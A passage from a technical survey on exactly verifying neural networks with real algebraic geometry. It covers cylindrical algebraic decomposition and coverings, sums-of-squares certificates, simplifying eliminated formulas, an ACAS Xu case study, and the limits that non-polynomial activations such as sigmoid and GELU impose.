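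The polynomial in this example can be written as the 32nd power of the bracket, but networks with wider layers generally have no such abbreviation. Pardo and Sebastián (2025), in *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function*, point out that algebraists already use squaring networks, which they call evaluation schemes, as a compact notation for polynomials. Squares are enough to express any product, because x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The polynomials produced by elimination can also be written in this form, which can be far shorter than a list of terms. But an auditor gains little from this, because the shorter form is another neural network.

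Exact evaluation also requires much more computation in deep networks. Squaring a fraction roughly doubles its digits, so twenty squaring layers turn a three-digit input into an output with about three million digits. Confirming a counterexample by evaluating the network takes seconds for the running example, but it can become a large calculation for a deep network.

A verifier that keeps h1 to h4 as variables avoids the billion terms at the start, but it has to do the heavy computation later, when it decides whether any values of those variables satisfy the formula.

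### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Tarski's own procedure is far too slow for this, because no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time (Basu 2014, *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry*). Today's complete solvers are based on cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in 1975. It relies on the fact that a polynomial cannot change sign without passing through zero. CAD divides space into finitely many cells on which every polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign, so testing one sample point in each cell is enough.

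*Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (Babatunde, England and Sadeghimanesh, 2026) illustrates this with the unit circle, x² + y² − 1 = 0. The first phase, projection, removes y and finds the values of x where the number of points on the circle changes. Since y = ±√(1 − x²), these are x = −1 and x = 1. For other polynomials, the algorithm finds these values with discriminants, which are zero where two roots of one polynomial merge, and resultants, which are zero where the roots of two polynomials meet.

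The two values divide the x-axis into five parts. The second phase, lifting, picks a sample x in each part and divides the vertical line above it at the roots in y:

| Part of the x-axis | Sample x | Roots in y | Cells above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | −2 | none | 1 |
| x = −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 < x < 1 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 5 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| x > 1 | 2 | none | 1 |

This gives 13 cells. The five in the middle row are the area below the circle, the lower arc, the inside, the upper arc and the area above. To check whether a point inside the circle can have x ≥ 1, a solver tests the 13 sample points. Only (0, 0) satisfies x² + y² < 1, and its x is 0, so the answer is UNSAT.

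The same cells can also be used to eliminate a quantifier. The statement "there exists a y with x² + y² < 1" is true exactly when x lies in the middle part of the x-axis, so it is equivalent to "−1 < x and x < 1".

With more variables, the algorithm has to project repeatedly. The resultant of two polynomials of degree d can have degree d², so starting from degree 2 the limit rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 after four projections. After nine it is 2^512, about 10^154. Nalbach and Kremer (2024), in *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers*, trace CAD's doubly exponential cost to these repeated resultants and discriminants. For s polynomials of degree at most d in k variables, Basu gives the running time as

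```
(s·d)^(2^O(k))
```

where O(k) means at most a constant times k. The verifier of a polynomial network therefore has two bad options. Keeping a variable for every neuron makes k large, and substituting the neurons away makes d large.

### How long the eliminated formula must be

In 1988, James Davenport and Joos Heintz constructed short quantified formulas and proved that every equivalent quantifier-free formula is doubly exponentially long. No method of quantifier elimination can therefore avoid this growth, even by simplifying its output.

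Squaring neurons show how a short formula can require such a long answer. Let one layer compute y = 2x² − 1. A single layer outputs 0 for two inputs, two layers in a row do so for four, and L layers for 2^L inputs, all between −1 and 1. With quantifiers, a formula can describe two layers while writing the layer's equation only once:

```
there exists z such that for all u and v:
    if (u, v) is (x, z) or (z, y), then v = 2u² − 1
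```

The variable z is the output of the first layer. Replacing the formula's last equation with a copy of the whole formula gives a formula for four layers, and every further round doubles the number of layers. After ten rounds, the formula has 30 quantified variables and describes 1,024 layers. The output is then 0 at exactly 2^1024 separate points, or about 10^308. In a quantifier-free formula about x, each of these points must be a root of one of the polynomials. A polynomial with t terms has fewer than 2t real roots, so the formula needs more than 10^307 terms.

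Such formulas switch between "there exists" and "for all" in every round. A verification query has only one block of existential quantifiers, and much better bounds apply. Safey El Din and Zhi (2009), in *Computing rational points in convex semi-algebraic sets and SOS decompositions*, restate them for whole-number coefficients of at most τ bits. If a program eliminates one block of k variables and leaves m others, the output has at most this size:

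| Part of the output formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Cases joined by "or" | s^((k+1)(m+1)) · d^O(km) |
| Atoms in each case | s^(k+1) · d^O(k) |
| Degree of each polynomial | d^O(k) |
| Bits in each coefficient | τ · d^O(km) |

This growth is only singly exponential in k. With more blocks, the exponents multiply. In the bound on the number of atoms, the exponent of s is 11 for ten variables in one block and 2^10 = 1,024 for ten variables in ten alternating blocks. Backdoor detection has two blocks, so it is much closer to the first case.

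If no variables remain, the output is "true" or "false", and the singly exponential bound applies to the running time. The algorithms that achieve this bound look for at least one point in each connected piece of the solution set, for example where the piece reaches furthest left or right, instead of dividing up the whole space. On the unit circle, these points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

Bär, Nalbach and colleagues (2023) observe in *Exploiting Strict Constraints in the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering* that complete solvers still rely on doubly exponential methods, even though singly exponential algorithms are known. According to Basu, a practical obstacle is that the faster algorithms first deform the solution set slightly, using symbols for infinitely small numbers, and exact calculation with these symbols is slow.

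### Three proofs of one UNSAT answer

A small query adapted from one by Bär and colleagues shows what an UNSAT certificate can look like in this arithmetic:

```
y > 1 − x²         y < x² − 1         −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

The first two constraints together require x² > 1, which the third rules out.

A full CAD for these constraints has 31 cells, and the formula is false at every sample point. *Proving UNSAT in SMT* (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2021) describes a serious gap in using the list of cells as a certificate. A checker can easily confirm that the cells fill the plane and that the formula is false at every sample point, but the list does not establish that the formula stays false throughout each cell. That follows from the theorems behind the projection phase, so the checker has to repeat the projection and rely on those theorems.

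A cylindrical algebraic covering needs fewer cells, which may overlap. The solver first picks a value for x, such as 1/4. The first constraint then requires y > 15/16 and the second requires y < −15/16, so no y works. Next, the solver finds an interval around 1/4 on which the same two constraints conflict. The curves 1 − x² and x² − 1 meet only at x = −1 and x = 1, so no y works for any x between them. The third constraint directly excludes x < −1/2 and x > 1.

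Only x = 1 remains, where y would have to be both positive and negative. Bär and colleagues found a way to skip such leftover points. Because the first two constraints are strict, they still contradict each other where the curves meet, so the excluded interval can include both endpoints. Four cells then cover the plane. Skipping a point saves more work when its coordinate is irrational, such as √2, because the solver would otherwise have to handle it symbolically.

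With more variables, the solver guesses their values one at a time. When the excluded intervals for one variable cover the whole line, the solver uses that covering to exclude an interval for the previous variable. The answer is UNSAT once the excluded intervals for the first variable cover the line. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but the argument looks much more like one a person would write.

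The third kind of certificate is an algebraic identity:

```
(y − 1 + x²) + (x² − 1 − y) + 2·(1 − x)·(x + 1/2) + (1 − x)  =  0
```

If some x and y satisfied the query, the first two brackets would be positive and the other two terms would be at least zero, so the sum could not be 0. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out. The identity extends a Farkas vector by allowing constraints to be multiplied together before they are added.

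The general methods can do unnecessary work on easy queries. For the constraints y > x + 1, y > 1 − x and y < 0, Babatunde and colleagues count 43 cells in a CAD and four in a covering. These constraints are linear, and the Farkas vector (1, 1, 2) combines them into the contradiction 0 > 2.

Babatunde and colleagues also studied which constraints a covering uses. In their example, y < 0 contributes to the conflict on both intervals of x but cannot cause a conflict on either by itself, so a program that looks for the smallest sufficient set of constraints has to track combinations. On problems from a standard collection, simple reduction rules settled 95.5 percent of the cases, and linear programming solved each of the others in under a millisecond. An auditor can also use the result to see which requirements the proof depends on.

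### Sums of squares

Suppose a network outputs y = x² − x + 1 and the property is y > 0. One line proves it for every real x:

```
x² − x + 1  =  (x − 1/2)² + 3/4
```

To find such identities, a program writes the polynomial as vᵀ·M·v, where v lists the terms up to half its degree and M is a symmetric matrix called a Gram matrix. In this example, v is (1, x) and M has the rows (1, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1). The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such M is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀ·M·w ≥ 0 for every vector w. Semidefinite programming, a relative of linear programming, searches numerically for such an M.

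Rounding the result to fractions works if there is some slack, much as it does for Farkas vectors. Safey El Din and Zhi cite a theorem that if an invertible Gram matrix exists, so does one with rational entries. The matrix above has determinant 3/4, so it can absorb small changes. The Gram matrix of (x − 1)² has determinant 0, and almost any rounding error makes it invalid. A certificate made of fractions does not always exist, because Claus Scheiderer has constructed polynomials with rational coefficients that are sums of squares over the real numbers but not over the rational numbers, settling a question that was still open in 2009.

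The size of M limits the method. For the network with ten inputs and five squaring layers, v can have 5,311,735 entries, and M then has about 14 trillion distinct entries.

Some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares. The best-known example is due to Theodore Motzkin:

```
x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1
```

It still has a short certificate if the identity may include a multiplier. Multiplying Motzkin's polynomial by (x² + y²)² gives

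```
x²y²·(x² + y² + 1)·(x² + y² − 2)²  +  (x² − y²)²
```

which is plainly never negative. The multiplier is positive except at x = y = 0, where the polynomial equals 1.

The Positivstellensatz, a theorem of Jean-Louis Krivine and Gilbert Stengle, guarantees that identities of this general kind always exist. If a system of polynomial constraints has no real solution, some combination of the constraints, their products and sums of squares gives an evident contradiction. It does for polynomial constraints what the Farkas lemma does for linear ones, but the known bounds on the size of the certificate are vastly worse. Henri Lombardi, Daniel Perrucci and Marie-Françoise Roy proved in *An Elementary Recursive Bound for Effective Positivstellensatz and Hilbert's 17th Problem* (2020) that a tower of five exponentials limits the degrees. For a polynomial of degree d in k variables that is never negative,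 the bound is

```
2^(2^(2^(d^(4^k))))
```

With d = 2 and k = 1, the bound is 2^(2^65536), although the identity for x² − x + 1 has degree 2. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it is a poor guide to typical certificates.

Verification queries usually have bounded inputs, which allows better degree bounds if the property also holds with a margin. For a fixed number of variables, Lorenzo Baldi and Bernard Mourrain (2023) proved a degree bound that is polynomial in the ratio between the size of the polynomial and its smallest value. But squaring layers can make that smallest value tiny. Five of them turn an input of 1/2 into 2^(−32), and ten turn it into 2^(−1024).

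### Proofs from current solvers

Most tools for these queries are SMT solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for a particular kind of arithmetic. Solvers for purely true-or-false formulas have had to supply certificates in their annual competition since 2013, and they share a common format. In 2021, Ábrahám and colleagues found nothing comparable for SMT solvers. The standard input language let users request a proof but left its format to each solver. A proof involving polynomial arithmetic would also have to justify every step that depends on CAD.

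Formally verifying CAD has proved difficult. Assia Mahboubi implemented it in the proof assistant Coq, but the project did not complete a correctness proof. In 2012, she and Cyril Cohen verified a different elimination method, whose running time, like that of Tarski's procedure, exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. In 2023, Katherine Kosaian, Yong Kiam Tan and André Platzer used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify another complete method, which combines Tarski's procedure with a later one. These results show that a decision procedure can be trustworthy, but they do not check the answers that fast solvers give.

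The solvers Z3 and Yices 2 use NLSAT, a method that excludes one cell after another until nothing is left. Its cells do not line up in cylinders, so even confirming that they cover the whole space can be hard. Coverings are more promising. They are available in SMT-RAT, Maple and cvc5, which won the 2022 competition for quantifier-free polynomial arithmetic. In the example above, a checker would need to confirm only that the two curves do not cross between −1 and 1, which means that 2 − 2x² has no root there. Classical methods can count the roots of a polynomial in one variable exactly. In higher dimensions, the same step requires showing that whole surfaces do not cross, which again requires part of the theory behind CAD.

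Nalbach and Kremer extended coverings to formulas with any arrangement of quantifiers in 2024 and presented a fine-grained proof system for them. The proof system specifies the steps a solver would have to write down, but a solver still has to produce them and a checker to verify them. Before using coverings, most solvers try faster, incomplete methods, such as narrowing the range of each variable or replacing products with linear approximations. Ábrahám and colleagues caution that a fully checked answer needs proofs from all of these methods.

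Algebraic identities avoid most of these problems, since a checker only needs to multiply them out. In *Verifying Nonlinear Real Formulas via Sums of Squares* (2007), John Harrison used an untrusted numerical program to search for the squares and the proof assistant HOL Light to check the resulting identity exactly. The trusted part is nearly as simple as a checker for Farkas vectors, but the search has to find a Gram matrix that grows quickly with the number of inputs and layers.

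## Simplifying quantifier-free formulas

Quantifier elimination produces a formula to read only when the question leaves some variables free. Property A of the running example asks whether y ≤ 1 for all x between −1 and 1. Every variable in it is quantified, so the answer is just "true". If the two numbers become parameters, the question is for which r and t the output stays at or below t for all x between −r and r. The answer is now a condition on r and t:

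```
r < 0   or   r ≤ t
```

Setting r = 1 and t = 1 gives property A again. Setting r = 10 shows that a sensor with values between −10 and 10 needs a limit t of at least 10. If r < 0, no x lies between −r and r, so the property holds because there are no inputs to check. An engineer who knows that r is not negative can drop the atom r < 0, which simplifies the condition to r ≤ t. However, dropping it makes one mistake harder to notice. Setting r = −1 gives 1 ≤ x ≤ −1, the swapped range that made every property provable, and the longer formula would have alerted a reader to it.

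A readable answer can also reveal an error in the question. Grohe and colleagues describe a bank's network F that rejects an application a, and they ask for the closest x that it would accept. Their formula requires that F(x) > 0.9 and that no y with F(y) > 0.9 is closer to a than x is. For a ReLU network, eliminating y leaves only "x = a and F(a) > 0.9", so no x satisfies the formula when a is rejected. Because the inequality is strict and the network's output changes continuously, every acceptable x has another acceptable point slightly closer to a. Replacing > with ≥ fixes the formula.

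### A shorter answer still needs a proof

Replacing a long formula L with a short formula S requires a proof that the two are equivalent, meaning that "L and not S" and "S and not L" are both UNSAT. Each query may need its own large certificate. In the extreme case, L is an unsatisfiable verification query and S is "false", so justifying the replacement takes a complete UNSAT proof. A program that always found the shortest equivalent formula could therefore decide every verification query, which is why a fast simplifier has to miss some simplifications.

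The proof for r ≤ t also happens to be short. If r ≥ 0, then x = r is an allowed input with output r, so t must be at least r. Conversely, if r ≤ t, every allowed x has |x| ≤ r ≤ t.

### Eliminating variables from linear constraints

A program can find the condition on r and t by looking for violations, which are inputs with −r ≤ x ≤ r and |x| > t. For positive x, these constraints put three lower bounds and one upper bound on x:

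```
0 < x      t < x      −r ≤ x      x ≤ r
```

Fourier–Motzkin elimination combines every lower bound with every upper bound, which gives 0 < r, t < r and −r ≤ r. The last inequality follows from the first, so r > 0 and r > t remain. For x ≤ 0, the same procedure gives r ≥ 0 and r > t, which also covers the case x > 0. A violation therefore exists exactly when r ≥ 0 and r > t, and negating this gives "r < 0 or r ≤ t".

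Every inequality the method produces is a weighted sum of old ones, so it has an entailment certificate. Conversely, if every lower bound on x is compatible with every upper bound, some x lies between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. Discarding a redundant inequality also needs an entailment certificate.

Eliminating one variable from n inequalities can produce about n²/4 new ones. Starting from 20, three eliminations can give 100, then 2,500, then 1,562,500. Most of them are usually redundant, so a practical program has to remove them as it goes. Monniaux (2018), in *A Quantifier Elimination Algorithm for Linear Real Arithmetic*, a paper that first appeared in 2008, does this for formulas that also contain "or":

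1. An SMT solver finds one solution of the formula.
2. The program lists which atoms are true and which are false for that solution. Together these conditions imply the formula.
3. It removes conditions one at a time, as long as the rest still imply the formula.
4. It eliminates the unwanted variables from the remaining conditions and adds the result to the answer.
5. It excludes everything the answer already covers and starts again, until no solution is left.

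The result depends on which violation the solver happens to find first. In the running example, if the first violation has negative x, the program derives "r ≥ 0 and r > t" and stops, with two atoms. If the first violation has positive x, the program derives "r > 0 and r > t". This misses the case r = 0 with a negative t, so a second round adds two more atoms. The result also depends on the order in which step 3 tries the conditions. In an example from Monniaux, one order leaves a single inequality and another leaves three, and no further condition can be removed in either case.

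Monniaux compared the program, Mjollnir, with other tools on a formula about a rate limiter, a component that restricts how fast a signal can change. Mjollnir took 1.4 seconds, Redlog, a widely used elimination package, took 182 seconds, and Mathematica had not finished after 12,000 seconds. A harder version that modelled floating-point arithmetic took Mjollnir 17 seconds, while the other packages ran out of memory. On the largest of three sets of random formulas, Mjollnir solved 73 out of 100 within five minutes, Redlog 27 and Mathematica one. These tests used software from 2008 and measured running time rather than the length of the answers.

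Monniaux attributes the advantage to simplifying during elimination, which older methods for linear arithmetic do not do. That explanation fits the rate limiter better than the random formulas, since one of the older methods, reimplemented in Mjollnir, still solved 62 of them. Monniaux also planned to make the program output proofs that another program could easily check.

### Simplifying under assumptions

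*Applying Linear Quantifier Elimination* (Loos and Weispfenning, 1993) develops one of the older methods, virtual substitution, for linear formulas. The method replaces "there exists an x such that F(x)" with several copies of F joined by "or", each with a different test value in place of x. With ten test values per variable, eliminating five variables can create 100,000 copies. Loos and Weispfenning found that the size of the results, rather than the running time, limited the method, and called for an efficient simplifier.

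Andreas Dolzmann and Thomas Sturm built a simplifier for Redlog. In *Simplification of Quantifier free Formulas over Ordered Fields* (1995), they treat simplification as essential to any effective elimination program. Dolzmann explains the methods in detail in *Algorithmic Strategies for Applicable Real Quantifier Elimination* (2000). He acknowledges that even with them, the output of elimination is generally too large for a person to understand, though often small enough for another program to use.

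The standard simplifier first handles each atom separately. It divides out common factors, removes repeated factors and decides atoms whose polynomial has an obvious sign, such as x² + 1 > 0. It then merges atoms whose polynomials differ only by a constant or a scale factor. For example, "x > 0 and 2x − 1 > 0 and 3x + 5 ≠ 0" becomes 2x > 1.

The most important step uses what Dolzmann calls a theory, a list of atoms that the simplifier may assume. In an "and", every atom becomes an assumption for the brackets beside it. In an "or", the negation of every atom does, because the other alternatives matter only when that atom is false. This formula, adapted from one of Dolzmann's, shows the effect:

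```
a = 0  and  ( b ≠ 0  or  ( c ≥ 0  and  ( d > 0  or  a = 0 ) ) )
```

The outer atom lets the simplifier assume a = 0 everywhere inside. The innermost bracket is then true, whatever d is, and five atoms shrink to three:

```
a = 0  and  ( b ≠ 0  or  c ≥ 0 )
```

Redlog's virtual substitution calls this simplifier constantly, and Dolzmann reports that the time it takes is negligible compared with the time it saves. The simplifier is fast partly because its tests are simple. It identifies polynomials that are never negative by checking for even powers with positive coefficients, or for repeated factors. It identifies x² − 2x + 1 as the square of x − 1, but it would leave x² − x + 1 > 0 in the formula, even though this holds for every x.

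Users can also supply assumptions, such as r ≥ 0 in the running example. Contradictory assumptions make the answer meaningless, just as an empty input range does. The simplifier reports an error when it detects a contradiction, but detecting every contradiction would be as hard as deciding a verification query. An auditor should therefore ask for values that satisfy all the assumptions.

### Equations and case distinctions

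Redlog also has slower methods for relationships that the standard simplifier overlooks. One of them uses Gröbner bases, which are systematically completed lists of equations. For example, suppose a formula states that x·y = 1 and y·z = 1 imply x = z. The Gröbner basis of the first two equations contains x − z, so the whole formula reduces to "true". An identity explains why:

```
x − z  =  z·(x·y − 1)  −  x·(y·z − 1)
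```

Both brackets on the right are zero, so x − z is zero too. A program that stored this identity would give the auditor a short proof of the simplification. The completed list may also be longer than the original equations, and the rewritten polynomials more complicated.

The tableau method changes how a formula divides into cases by splitting on the sign of a polynomial p that occurs often in it. It makes three copies of the formula, for p < 0, p = 0 and p > 0, simplifies each under its assumption, and merges copies that come out the same. An automatic version tries every polynomial in the formula and keeps the smallest result if it is smaller than the original.

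The condition for a·x² + b·x + c = 0 to have a real root shows what the tableau can add. Treating quadratic, linear and constant equations separately gives seven atoms:

```
     (a ≠ 0  and  b² − 4ac ≥ 0)
or   (a = 0  and  b ≠ 0)
or   (a = 0  and  b = 0  and  c = 0)
```

The standard simplifier cannot shorten this formula. Every atom is inside one of the three brackets, and assumptions do not pass from one bracket to the next. A tableau on a gives "b² − 4ac ≥ 0" for negative a and the same condition for positive a, so the two copies merge. For a = 0 it gives "b ≠ 0 or c = 0". The result has five atoms:

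```
(a ≠ 0  and  b² − 4ac ≥ 0)   or   (a = 0  and  (b ≠ 0  or  c = 0))
```

Getting to four takes a detour. When a = 0, the expression b² − 4ac equals b², which is never negative, so adding "b² − 4ac ≥ 0" to the second case changes nothing. The formula now has six atoms, but both cases share this condition, which can move to the front. What remains is "a ≠ 0 or (a = 0 and …)", in which the atom a = 0 is unnecessary:

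```
b² − 4ac ≥ 0   and   (a ≠ 0  or  b ≠ 0  or  c = 0)
```

A program that accepted only steps that shorten the formula would never find this simplification. Dolzmann similarly notes that with tableaux, continuing from a longer intermediate result sometimes leads to a shorter final one.

### Building a formula from cells

Programs based on cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) instead determine which cells of the parameter space make the quantified formula true, then have to describe those cells with a quantifier-free formula. Christopher Brown's method, implemented in the program QEPCAD B, tries to find the fewest polynomials whose signs separate the true cells from the false ones.

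For the running example, eliminating x gives the four polynomials r, t, r − t and r + t. Their zero lines divide the (r, t) plane into 17 cells. The answer is "true" on 11 of them and "false" on the other six. Wherever the answer changes, either r or r − t changes sign, so the program can drop the other two polynomials. This leaves nine cells, and the signs of r and r − t on them give the formula "r < 0 or r − t ≤ 0".

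Sometimes the available polynomials are not enough to express the answer. If the answer is x > 1 and the only polynomial is x² − 1, a formula cannot separate x > 1 from x < −1, because x² − 1 is positive on both. The program then has to add another polynomial, such as the derivative 2x, and can write "x² − 1 > 0 and x > 0". Collins's original method added derivatives in advance, whereas Brown's adds polynomials only when necessary. Nalbach and Kremer note that QEPCAD B often works with a coarser decomposition than a naive CAD program, which makes shorter formulas possible.

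Formulas can also refer to roots directly, as in "x is greater than the second root of x² − 1". Chen notes in *Simplification of Cylindrical Algebraic Formulas* that these formulas need no extra polynomials and show their case distinctions clearly, but that the formulas solvers produce are usually very long.

QEPCAD B can also shorten formulas from other programs. For formulas too large for a single run, Brown wrote SLFQ, a small program that breaks a formula into parts and calls QEPCAD B on them repeatedly. This finds relationships that Redlog's quick tests miss, but every call has to compute a CAD, which can be slow.

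### Black-box and white-box simplification

Brown and Strzebonski (2010), in *Black-box/white-box simplification and applications to quantifier elimination*, look for a compromise that is fast enough to run inside other algorithms. Their black-box part treats each factor of a polynomial as a symbol with an unknown sign. Suppose a formula contains these three atoms:

```
f·g > 0        g·h > 0        f·h > 0
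```

In the conjunction f·g > 0 ∧ g·h > 0 ∧ f·h > 0, the third atom is redundant for any polynomials f, g and h. Multiplying the first two atoms gives f·g²·h > 0, and g² is positive, so f·h > 0. Signs multiply the way bits add modulo 2, so a program can find such redundancies with ordinary linear algebra.

The white-box part examines the terms within the factors. If a formula already contains x > 0 and y > 0, every term of x²·y + 3x + 1 is positive, so the atom x²·y + 3x + 1 > 0 is redundant.

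*Creating a Fast SMT Solver for the Theory of Real Non-Linear Constraints* (Vale-Enriquez, 2018) extends both parts so that they output a reason for every deduction and still run in polynomial time. In the example, the reason for deleting the last atom would be the pair x > 0 and y > 0. Vale-Enriquez added the reasons because an SMT solver must identify which assumptions led to a contradiction, and tested the resulting solver on 7,434 standard problems. An auditor could also use the reasons to check each deletion separately instead of proving two large formulas equivalent.

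Later simplification methods have also mostly been designed to help solvers. In *Pre- and Inprocessing in SMT Solving for Real Algebra*, Kirchner (2023) adapted a related partial solver so that it can run repeatedly during a search and undo its steps when the search backtracks. Wada and Terui, who extended the white-box algorithm, define simplification as reducing the number of polynomials in a formula, because elimination runs faster with fewer polynomials.

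### When fewer atoms help a reader

Dolzmann lists several goals for a simple formula, including few atoms, simple polynomials and a Boolean structure that people can follow, and notes that they can conflict. The condition for a real root shows how:

| Atoms | Condition for a·x² + b·x + c = 0 to have a real root |
|---|---|
| 7 | (a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0) or (a = 0 and b ≠ 0) or (a = 0 and b = 0 and c = 0) |
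| 5 | (a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0) or (a = 0 and (b ≠ 0 or c = 0)) |
| 4 | b² − 4ac ≥ 0 and (a ≠ 0 or b ≠ 0 or c = 0) |
| 3 | b² − 4ac ≥ 0 and (a² + b² ≠ 0 or c = 0) |
| 1 | b² − 4ac ≥ 0, assuming a ≠ 0 |

Most people who remember school algebra can check the version with seven atoms line by line, because each line covers one type of equation. The version with four atoms is easier to evaluate, but a reader has to notice that b² − 4ac ≥ 0 always holds when a = 0. The version with three atoms just combines two atoms into a sum of squares. Redlog's standard simplifier would undo that step, because it splits such sums to keep polynomials simple.

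Factoring involves the same choice. The inequality

```
a²b + 2a² − 2ab − 4a + b + 2  >  0
```

is a single atom, but few readers could tell when it holds. The left side equals (a − 1)²·(b + 2), so the inequality means "a ≠ 1 and b > −2". Two atoms are far clearer than one here. Factoring does not always help, though. The polynomial x¹⁰⁰ − 1 has two terms, and dividing it by x − 1 leaves a factor with 100.

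A disjunctive normal form is a list of cases joined by "or". Some people prefer it because they can check each case separately, and Dolzmann counts it as a comprehensible structure, but it can be enormous. Twenty brackets of the form "p = 0 or q = 0", joined by "and", contain 40 atoms, while their disjunctive normal form has 1,048,576 cases of 20 atoms each, or about 21 million atoms. The formula of a ReLU network has the same shape, with one bracket per neuron, and the conversion would list the network's activation patterns.

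Elimination also removes information about individual neurons. The condition r ≤ t contains neither h1 nor h2, so a reader cannot tell from it which neuron produces the largest output or which one to change. Grohe and colleagues call questions of this kind model-agnostic, because two networks that compute the same function always get the same answer. They contrast this with a query language, similar to SQL, that works directly on neurons and weights and could be used to find, for instance, which neurons contribute little to a particular output. They prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, this language can also express every linear question about the function.

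Two studies provide some evidence on whether people find shorter formulas easier. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman found that people have more trouble learning a category from examples when the shortest formula that describes it is longer. His subjects did not read formulas, so the result concerns the complexity of the idea rather than of the text. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues had people work with small sets of rules. More complex rules took longer to use, and new intermediate concepts slowed people down more than repeated variables did. This suggests that counting every repetition of an atom exaggerates the difficulty, and that keeping the neurons in a formula would slow the reader down, although it would preserve the link to the network. Both studies used material much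 shorter and simpler than the polynomial formulas that elimination produces.

### Quantifier elimination on a collision avoidance network

Three engineers at Honeywell Aerospace tried Redlog on a trained network. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, took one of the ACAS Xu networks and asked how far its inputs could move from a given point before the score for "clear of conflict" changed by more than 0.000003. The answer was a single atom:

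```
δ ≤ 0.00460093247
```

Here δ is the largest change allowed in any input, after scaling. Redlog derived the limit on δ in 4.5 seconds, and an engineer can use it directly. Other verifiers had to approach such a limit by testing successive values of δ.

The formula is short, however, because it has one parameter, δ, and describes a region where the network is nearly linear. Ren and colleagues first computed the range of every neuron for δ up to 0.01 and removed the neurons that could not change phase, so the result relies on the assumption δ ≤ 0.01. The largest output change at δ = 0.01 was 0.00000651. Scaling this change in proportion to δ gives a limit of 0.00461, which is within 0.2 percent of the exact answer.

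Redlog could handle six to eight neurons with an undecided phase in a few tens of seconds. One more could push the time above 1,000 seconds. Ren and colleagues computed exact output ranges around five points, with a limit of two hours for each:

| Largest input change | Points finished | Time for those points (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 of 5 | 21–112 |
| 0.01 | 1 of 5 | 75 |
| 0.025 | 0 of 5 | – |

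For larger regions, they replaced some neurons with their ranges and split the inputs. This proved that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500 on one network, in 32 parts that took 82 seconds each on average, or 2,624 seconds in total. They gave the same 2,624 seconds as the projected time for all 45 networks and compared it with 14,603 seconds for ReluVal, a verifier based on interval arithmetic. But at 2,624 seconds per network, all 45 would need about 118,000 seconds of computation, eight times ReluVal's total, although many computers could share it.

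Verifiers for ReLU networks have since improved mainly on closed queries, which the annual competition also tests. Grohe and colleagues returned to questions with parameters in 2024, mainly to study which questions a language can express. They note that elimination takes polynomial time in principle when the question is fixed and a quantifier-free formula describes the network's function, but they call the algorithms "notoriously complex". For an engineer who needs one safe limit, testing several values of δ with a fast verifier is usually more practical than elimination. Each test is a closed query, and if the verifier produces proofs, each "holds" result comes with its own certificate.

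## Sigmoid, tanh, softmax and other non-polynomial activations

Farkas vectors and algebraic identities work only for networks that compute with sums, products and comparisons. The sigmoid, σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z), also uses the exponential function, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every query about a network that contains it. Verifiers can still prove many properties of such networks exactly by enclosing the sigmoid between functions they can handle.

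### Why no polynomial formula fits

Polynomial arithmetic can express more than polynomials. For example, y = √x means that y ≥ 0 and y² = x, and y = 1/x means that x·y = 1. Whenever a formula of this kind defines y as a function of x, the two satisfy some polynomial equation P(x, y) = 0, where P is not simply zero. The exponential function satisfies no such equation. Sorted by powers of e^x, the equation would be

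```
pₙ(x)·e^(nx)  +  …  +  p₁(x)·e^x  +  p₀(x)  =  0
```

For large x, the first term is far larger than the others combined, so the sum cannot stay zero. A formula for the sigmoid would give one for the exponential function, because e^z = σ(z) / (1 − σ(z)). No such formula exists even on a short interval, because the left side of the equation is an analytic function, and an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

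Common network components differ in what they need:

| Component | Exact description | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | s ≥ 0, s² = v + ε, y·s = x − m | polynomial |
| Sigmoid | y·(1 + e^z) = e^z | exponential |
| tanh | y = 2σ(2z) − 1 | exponential |
| Softmax | yᵢ·(e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ) = e^zᵢ | exponential |
| GELU | y = z·Φ(z) | error function |

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by √(v + ε), where v is their variance and ε is a small constant, so it stays within polynomial arithmetic.

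A verifier can often ignore softmax when it is the last layer of a classifier. Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so it doesn't affect properties that depend only on which class has the highest score. This shortcut is not available inside an attention layer, because later layers use the exact values that softmax outputs.

GELU, an activation common in language models, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than z. Φ is a rescaled version of the error function, which integrates e^(−t²). Lou van den Dries, Angus Macintyre and David Marker showed in *Logarithmic-Exponential Power Series* (1997) that no formula with sums, products, exponentials and quantifiers defines the error function. However, a formula with quantifiers can define the exponential using the error function, because the slope of the error function is a multiple of e^(−z²).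 Deciding all formulas with the error function is therefore at least as hard as deciding all formulas with the exponential.

Many programs approximate GELU with a formula based on tanh, which needs only the exponential. The approximation differs from exact GELU by up to about 0.0005, so an auditor has to know which version the deployed network uses.

### From networks to Tarski's problem and back

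Tarski's exponential function problem, open since the 1950s, is whether an algorithm can decide every formula of real arithmetic that may also contain e^x. In 2023, Isac and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every query about networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. NLReLU is a rarely used activation that computes ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

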